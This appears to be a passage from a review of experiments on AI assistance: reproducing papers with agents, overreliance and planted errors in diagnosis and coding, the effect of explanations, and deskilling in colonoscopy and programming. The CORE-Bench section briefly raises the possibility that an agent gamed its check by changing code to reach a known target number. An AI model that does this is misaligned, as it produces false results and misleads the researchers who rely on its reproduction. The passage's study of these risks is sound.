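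This assistant made people both faster and more accurate, unlike GPT-4 on the brand task. The highlighting may have contributed, because it let students check a recommendation without reading the whole file. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting reduced the time needed to review a complaint by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

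Worledge and colleagues describe their test as conservative because the students had more time and resources than court staff. Staff in a hurry might gain more from the assistant, but they might also check its recommendations less carefully, which would make the trial's results too optimistic.

The 6.0% figure also gives equal weight to errors with very different consequences. Overlooking a defect can cost a debtor part of their wages, while questioning a sound claim takes up some of the court's time and delays the company that is suing.

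### When nobody knows the right answer

Researchers sometimes check a scientific paper by running its published code to see whether they get the same result. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether AI agents can do this. The best agents now score close to 100%, so Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small randomized trial, reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, to find out whether these agents also help people.

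The researchers chose 20 papers, half from machine learning and half from the social sciences, and picked one result from each. Five of the researchers took part as participants. Each attempted five papers with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and five with web search but no generative AI, for 50 sessions in all. Nobody attempted a paper they had seen during selection.

Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 2.8. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. The participants knew which condition they were in and had a stake in the study, so they may have worked harder in some sessions than in others, though this bias would have to be large to double the time.

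| Result of the session | With agent | Without agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the paper | 15 | 11 |
| Close enough to count as a match | 3 | 4 |
| Failure | 7 | 10 |

The agent seems to have reduced failures, but five of the ten failures without the agent were sessions that ran out of time. Among finished sessions, 7 of 25 (28%) failed with the agent and 5 of 20 (25%) failed without it. This is not a fair comparison of accuracy, because the papers in the unfinished sessions may have been the hardest. Still, the results suggest that the agent mainly helped people finish.

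Matching a paper's result is an imperfect measure of correctness. A careful person should fail to match a published number that is wrong or that the published code cannot produce. Nadgir and colleagues deliberately included two papers that earlier replicators had not been able to reproduce perfectly. Participants and agents also knew the number they were aiming for, so an agent could have reached it by changing something in the code that it should have left alone. The instructions prohibited this, but the researchers had no independently verified answers, and they say that they therefore could not assess correctness.

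Some of the agents' mistakes would have been easy to miss. In one session, the agent ran the code on the wrong sample until the participant told it to consult the paper. In another, it used the settings in the code instead of following its instructions. Participants caught these mistakes, but in 19 of the 25 sessions the agent did all the work on its own, and a similar mistake might have gone unnoticed if it produced a plausible number.

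Because the benchmark's answers are known, Nadgir and colleagues could compare types of failure. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, the software through which a model runs commands and uses files, but its results differed between them on 12 of the 39 tasks. Across all the models tested, 14 of the 26 failures with one scaffold, CORE-Agent, came from using the wrong measure or calculation, compared with none of the 20 failures with the other, OpenCode. With OpenCode, the agents ran out of time, gave up or could not get the necessary software to work. A user who gets no answer knows to try another way, but might publish a wrong number without noticing the error.

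### Classifying and weighting errors

To detect changes like these, researchers have to decide what counts as each kind of error before they see the results. Otherwise they can merge or split categories until the comparison looks the way they hoped. The categories should cover both common human mistakes and typical AI mistakes, and graders should check both groups' work for all of them.

| Error | How a grader can find it |
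|---|---|
| Missing fact or argument | Compare the work with a list drawn up in advance |
| Wrong conclusion | Compare it with a verified answer |
| Invented source | Look up every source |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Read the passage |
| Wrong data or calculation | Repeat the calculation from the original data |

Most of these checks take longer than reading a report and scoring it out of ten, and they require different knowledge. The BCG graders could judge whether a recommendation was persuasive without knowing the right answer, but they would have needed that answer to judge whether the recommendation was correct. Asking users to report errors takes less work, but it finds only the errors they notice, as with the AI scribes.

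AI can do some of the checking. When Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in excerpts from legal briefs, an agent running GPT-5 caught 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55%. Together these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. It was also weaker on subtle errors. It could give human graders a list of citations to examine first, but it can't replace them.

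Graders also disagree about what is an error. Worledge and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Reviewers agreed 92% of the time on whether the files supported the size of the debt. But most cases passed, so reviewers would have agreed about 84% of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.50. The researchers therefore had three people review each case independently and used the majority's answer.

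They also sorted defects by whether the court would have to reject the claim, reduce the award or ask for a correction. These categories are easier to defend than an arbitrary scale from "minor" to "severe" because they follow from the law. In other fields, the people harmed by errors could help set the weights. Researchers should publish the count for each category along with the weighted total, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

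Serious errors are often rare, which makes them hard to study. About eight of the audited cases (4%) had a defect that should have prevented judgment. None lacked the required sworn declaration, so even a large trial using those cases could not show whether AI helps reviewers notice a missing declaration. Researchers can plant such defects in the files and measure how often each group misses them. To estimate how many mistakes AI would prevent in practice, they would need to multiply the difference between the groups' miss rates by how often the defects occur in real cases.

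Researchers also need to choose a denominator for the error rate. If AI helps people write more, total errors may rise even though each page contains fewer. Errors per report matter to a client who relies on the whole report, while errors per claim better measure how far to trust any one sentence.

How much harm an error does depends on whether someone catches it. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, students using o1-preview produced seven more fabrications than students without AI, or about one extra for every 36 pieces of work. A law firm that looks up every citation before filing would probably catch them, and would mainly lose the time spent checking. A trial that stops timing when a student hands in a memo leaves out such later work, which METR counted in its trial of programmers, and may overstate how much time the AI saves.

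## Do users notice when the AI is wrong?

Most trials of AI assistance average their results over correct and incorrect advice. If the AI is rarely wrong, that average can look good even when users fail to catch most of its mistakes. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch those mistakes needs to know how often they do. To measure this, researchers often put errors into the advice and randomly choose who sees them.

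### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right and would have helped. Each has its own rate:

overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

underreliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice

In the joint-accuracy formula, c is the overreliance rate among users who were initially right, and 1 − a is the underreliance rate among users who were initially wrong.

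Suppose an assistant gives an analyst 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The analyst accepts 64 of the 100. The firm then adds written explanations, and the analyst accepts 80. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Before | Explanations improve judgment | Explanations only persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
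| Total accepted | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| Underreliance rate | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| Overreliance rate | 20% | 20% | 80% |

A firm that records only total acceptance can't tell whether explanations help the analyst recognize wrong advice or only persuade the analyst to accept advice. If they only persuade, the analyst accepts 80% of the correct advice and 80% of the incorrect advice.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation, which ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.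 In an exploratory analysis, the explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones.

### Planting errors at random

Suppose radiologists read 90% of scans correctly when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong. Some of that difference is probably due to the scans themselves, because the AI is likely to fail on the hardest ones, which the radiologists might have misread anyway. If researchers randomly assign radiologists to see a right or wrong answer on the same scan, both groups face the same difficulty.

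A team led by researchers at LUMS, which also ran the earlier Pakistani trial of GPT-4o, used this design between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes. As in the earlier trial, all had taken a 20-hour AI course. They could use conventional resources, and consulting GPT-4o's recommendations was optional. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the vignettes.

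Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The 14 points probably understate how much a wrong recommendation hurt someone who read it. Only half of the vignettes had errors, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted GPT-4o. If the errors affected only those physicians, and only on the three flawed vignettes, the effect was about

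14 / (0.5 × 0.7) = 40 points

This estimate is rough because a physician who spotted a mistake in one vignette might also have distrusted sound advice in the next, in which case part of the loss was due to underreliance.

Still, most physicians were apparently not misled. If the flawed group did as well as the other group on the three sound vignettes, its physicians must have chosen the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed vignettes.

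No group in this trial worked without GPT-4o, so the 14 points measure the difference between good advice and partly bad advice, not whether partly bad advice is worse than none. In the earlier Pakistani trial, trained physicians without AI scored only 43%, but the two trials are only roughly comparable, because physicians with unaltered GPT-4o scored 71% in one and 85% in the other. A third group without AI would have separated the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

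Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

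### Do explanations improve judgment?

Users who can see the AI's reasoning may be able to spot where it goes wrong, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists in late 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from a 2024 version of GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. They left GPT-4's own mistakes in place and added none.

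| | Bare answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in points | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed the first diagnosis when it was right | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Followed the first diagnosis when it was wrong | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

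The brackets in the second row give 95% confidence intervals. The last two rows show ranges because GPT-4 sometimes gave a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation, or the reverse.

Radiologists did best when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. The last row doesn't support this very well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer. But with the reasoning, GPT-4 was right in one more case, and radiologists followed its right diagnoses slightly more often.

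In a separate analysis, the researchers included only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare answer, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues object that this analysis excludes the cases where the format mattered most. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression on all the cases that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. So the reasoning may have improved judgment a little, but much of its benefit could have come from GPT-4 giving better answers.

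Radiologists were clearly more likely to accept GPT-4's mistakes when it gave them a list of five diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list, yet radiologists still mostly chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so people stop thinking of others. However, GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in different formats. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without it, so agreeing with a wrong answer is not always overreliance.

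Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether the user can check it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran experiments on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. They measured how often people agreed with the AI's right answers, and how often people rejected its wrong answers and found the correct ones.

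On the visual puzzles, people who saw a written explanation agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. None of the extra information the researchers tried significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone. In a separate experiment, seeing the explanation after the answer made people more confident but no more accurate.

The results for the logic questions, with 20 people in each group, were very different:

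| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's explanation improved both rates, which persuasion alone can't do. This is probably because readers can check a written argument against the text of a logic question, whereas a description of a visual pattern still leaves them to work out the pattern themselves. The highlighting that helped law students review debt cases also pointed them to something they could check. Even with the best explanations, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

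On the logic questions, people who saw the probabilities recovered from more errors than people who saw only the answer, but they also rejected more right answers, and their accuracy was slightly lower. A trial of a warning therefore needs to include right advice as well as wrong. If a colour-coded confidence signal or a reminder to check the AI had the same effects, it would look like a success in a trial that measured only overreliance.

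*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with several kinds of explanation. Explanations from a language model increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the same research, reports that physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion. Asking for the user's answer first may therefore reduce overreliance, although Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders.

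### Checking without finding the error

People can miss errors even when they are looking for them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch in two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

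Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, users checked the code beyond the required minimum, but much of this checking could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the total should be zero.

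In 34 of the 43 misses, participants never produced evidence that could have shown them the problem. In five, they produced it but didn't realize what it meant. In the last four, they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. It seems people need to know the subject well enough to guess where the AI might have gone wrong, and using AI often doesn't teach them that.

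### Are planted errors realistic?

The main objection to these trials is that researchers choose the errors. Obvious errors make users look more careful than they are, and very subtle ones make them look careless. This is a serious problem because the choice can change the results a lot. In the programming study, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. The overall figure of 39% would have been very different with another set of defects, so it is not a general rate at which programmers catch mistakes.

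Using the model's own errors, as Spitzer and Cohen did, largely solves this problem. But current systems are probably wrong much less often in much of the work people use them for than the AI was in these studies. The AI was wrong on 40% of Cohen's questions, and the LUMS researchers altered half of the vignettes for one of their groups. In the programming study, the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of six tasks.

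Making AI errors more common in a trial than in practice distorts the results in two opposite ways. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50% of the trial's cases and users accept 30% of its errors, or 15 per 100 cases. In practice, the AI might be wrong in only 4% of cases, but users might be less watchful and accept 75% of its errors, or 3 per 100 cases. The trial would overstate the number of accepted errors fivefold, but users would also appear to catch 70% of errors when in practice they catch only 25%.

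There is some evidence that people become less watchful when errors are rare. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively. People who had seen more errors relied on the tool less, but a fivefold rise in the failure rate lowered bids by less than a quarter. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

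Recent experience may matter more than the overall rate. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure.

Participants can also realize that they are being tested. After the researchers showed them their results halfway through, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Some of the increase may come from practice, but one participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", and most people at work don't expect traps.

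Psychologists have found a similar problem in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this prevalence effect among people labelling images. In one of its studies, when only 10% of images contained a target, combining more people's judgments led to more misses. This happens when most individuals miss the target. If each of three people independently misses 60% of targets, a majority vote misses 65%. Counting a target as found if any one of them reports it would reduce this to 22%, but would cause more false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to a team that reviews AI output for rare mistakes.

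### Testing with naturally occurring errors

A more realistic trial would take place during ordinary work and study the errors the AI makes there. For each case, the software would record the AI's answer and randomly show or hide it, as the Swedish dispatch software did with its risk scores. Experts who had not seen the AI's answer would later determine the correct one. They would need to review a random sample of all cases, including those where the user agreed with the AI, because those would include the errors users missed.

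Comparing the AI's hidden answers with those of users who couldn't see them shows how often people make the AI's mistakes on their own. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, users give its wrong answer in 30% of cases if they can see it and 12% if they can't. Showing the answer then adds 18 percentage points, and users would have made the other 12 points of mistakes anyway. The same comparison in cases where the AI was right would show how much it helps.

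Such a trial would have to be large. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, researchers would need about 5,000 cases to get 200 errors, half of them shown and half hidden. At Penda Health, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found only about 80 doubtful ones. A trial with planted errors can be much smaller. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the registration of the LUMS trial, calculated that 50 physicians would be enough to detect a difference of 8 points.

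Planting serious errors in the care of real patients would be unethical, so trials that test serious errors will have to keep using vignettes. Researchers can make the vignettes more realistic by taking errors that a model has made in practice, mixing them with many sound answers, and running the trial long enough that participants stop expecting planted errors. They could also randomize how often the errors appear, which would show directly how quickly people stop checking for them.

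## Does working with AI weaken skills?

People who know a subject well catch more of an AI system's mistakes, as advanced programmers did in the study of silent defects. But people usually learn a subject by doing the work, so if AI does more of that work, fewer people may learn enough to check it. Experts also fear losing their own skills. In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared this would happen through over-reliance on AI.

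### Temporary dips, lost skills and skills never learned

People might do badly without AI after using it for three reasons. They may be in a temporary dip because the help they expected has just disappeared. They may have lost an ability they used to have, which is deskilling. Or they may never have acquired the ability. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes this last problem as the more awkward one because it affects novices, whom companies are already hiring less.

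Suppose one group practises a task with AI and another practises without it, and researchers then test everyone without AI. The table shows invented average scores out of 100.

| | Before practice | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised without AI | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Practised with AI: temporary dip | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Practised with AI: failure to learn | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Practised with AI: lost skill | 50 | 40 | 40 |

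If researchers test people only once, just after practice, the AI group scores lower whether its members got worse, failed to improve, or fell behind only temporarily. A baseline test shows whether people got worse or failed to improve. A delayed follow-up shows whether the gap closes, though it adds to the cost, and people may use AI in the meantime. Researchers also need a group that practised without AI. Otherwise, people who failed to learn would look unharmed because their scores stayed the same.

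Scores with AI are no substitute for tests without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people who played a disc game with AI assistance finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for 100 people without it. In later rounds without AI, the assisted group had no reliable advantage, although they still rated their own success more highly. The better people had done with AI, the worse they tended to do alone (a correlation of −0.31).

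Here, too, people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask for AI help. Afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute and the others solved 3.86, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The researchers also randomly varied the cost of AI help, and comparing people offered it at different costs would avoid this problem.

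*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) studies the same problem in competitive programming. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one uses it to replace practice and the other uses it to get more out of practice. Yao follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that does not enforce restrictions on AI, and links them to two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds selecting people who had actually learned. The study was not randomized, so it can't show how much AI changed what anyone learned.

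### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. Participants worked with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before, so the trial measures whether AI hinders learning a new skill rather than whether it erodes existing ones.

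The researchers randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The programmers then took a quiz without AI on understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

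The average quiz score was 50% with AI and 67% without, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The reported effect size implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 quiz points, so the trial is too small to show whether AI reduced learning slightly or severely.

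The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the time limit probably reduced the measured difference. Some AI users also spent a long time talking to the assistant, and one spent 11 minutes composing questions.

The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people without AI had to work out what had gone wrong. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by doing this. That is plausible, but the trial did not vary the number of errors independently of access to AI.

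The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
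| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These results don't show that programmers can avoid the harm by asking for explanations, because the 86% is the average of two people and participants chose how to use the assistant. Curious people may ask more questions and also learn more, while people who keep asking AI to fix their code may have been struggling already. To test whether asking for explanations helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using AI.

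Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people slower and "dumber". The trial is reasonable evidence that people who used AI understood a new library, Trio, less well immediately afterwards, but it doesn't show that AI made them slower. The participants received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. Although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior", more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

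The trial also held the number of tasks fixed. An earlier version had five, but Shen and Tamkin cut the number to two, partly because people with AI got further and so encountered more concepts. This made the groups easier to compare, but it removed one way AI could help people learn. A programmer who finishes sooner might learn less from each task but still learn more in a week by doing more tasks.

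Shen and Tamkin's study used GPT-4o, an old model, and the assistant only answered when asked. They expect agents that do nearly all the work to have a larger effect. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents do improve productivity but harm understanding.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens in the minutes after people lose access to AI. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and their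 pay did not depend on getting answers right.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, revised design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. Counting people who failed an attention check, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone excluded would have failed all the final problems, including them would have brought both groups' averages to about 55%.

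The researchers fixed this in the revised design by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand and basing exclusions on that test. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions participants had already seen, and removed the sidebar at the same point. The gap in scores shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant, although it was in the reading experiment. So the evidence that AI lowered scores is stronger than the evidence that it made people give up.

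In the revised experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But the people who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, 12 points above the control group. Most of them had never sent the AI a message, so it can't have caused their success. They were probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy fractions. Differences in ability or motivation could also explain some of the low scores among people who asked for answers.

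These experiments do not show deskilling, because adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow by comparison. The control group may also have done better because they had just practised on similar problems, with corrections when they got one wrong. Or people in the AI group may have been annoyed at losing their assistant and seen no reason to try. A second test the next day would help separate the effects of practice and annoyance, because annoyance should fade faster than the benefit of practice.

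Liu and colleagues tested people only within a few minutes after they removed the AI, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. But they cite a randomized trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework performed worse later, so some effects may outlast the session.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Deskilling is easier to study in experts, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

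*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

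The deskilling result comes from an observational before-and-after comparison, even though the centres were taking part in a randomized trial that switched AI on or off by date. That trial began when the centres started using AI, so its randomization can't make the earlier period comparable with the later one.

The centres also became busier that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which gave them room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

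The patients were also slightly younger after AI was introduced, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for sex and age group barely changed the result. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

A loss of unaided skill alone also makes it hard to explain the results of colonoscopies done with AI. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% at the same centres before they had AI. This suggests a change in patients or workload, but it could also mean that doctors had become less attentive even when using AI. After adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant.

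*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections, including that doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it seems because doctors found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, and the confidence interval allows for a fall of almost half in that rate.

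The drop was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop was not statistically significant. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest drop, 12 percentage points. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who have had an unusually good three months tend to do less well in the next three.

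If Budzyń and colleagues are right about deskilling, other trials may overstate how much AI helps. In their study, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% when they compared colonoscopies from the same months, but detection with AI was no higher than it had been before AI arrived. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials, AI raised detection in colonoscopy by an average of 8.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this gain reflects control groups whose doctors had become worse at working without AI. This could happen in any trial that repeatedly switches the same people between working with and without AI.

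Another study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed doctors at a single centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half of its rooms and divided patients evenly between the rooms with and without it. The title of an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". Three years is long enough for habits to form, and a sudden change in the centre's patients would have affected both sets of rooms. But this study was observational too. If doctors worked in both kinds of room, growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill, because there would be no group of doctors without AI to compare them with.

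More recently, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* examined the question in a prospective trial, in which the researchers planned their measurements in advance instead of using old records. The trial includes endoscopists with different levels of experience, which is useful because beginners may fail to learn skills and experts may lose them. It measures the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which Norway's national registry uses as a convenient proxy for the adenoma detection rate. This measure excludes smaller polyps, so the trial could miss a decline in doctors' ability to spot them.

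A study planned in advance still needs randomization. Budzyń and colleagues suggest randomized crossover trials, but these would suffer from carryover if a skill lost during the period with AI did not return in time for the period without it. A cleaner design would randomize whole centres to get AI either now or a year later, and test every doctor without AI before the year starts, when it ends and some months afterwards.

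### AI practice that builds skill

AI could also make people better at working alone. If an AI system marks a polyp that a trainee has overlooked, the trainee may learn what to look for. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when working independently than those who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

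Randomized trials in education give better evidence on how an AI tutor's design affects learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse than the control group once they had to work alone. A version that guided students towards the answer largely avoided this harm. It therefore makes little sense to look for a single effect of AI on skill.

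However, AI assistance that avoids weakening skills may still not improve them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that made people more aware of how they were using AI. On a later test without AI, people who got the feedback scored close to the group that had never had AI, but not above it. According to the paper, earlier work on assistants that hold back answers found a similar result, with losses prevented but no gains yet over practice without AI.

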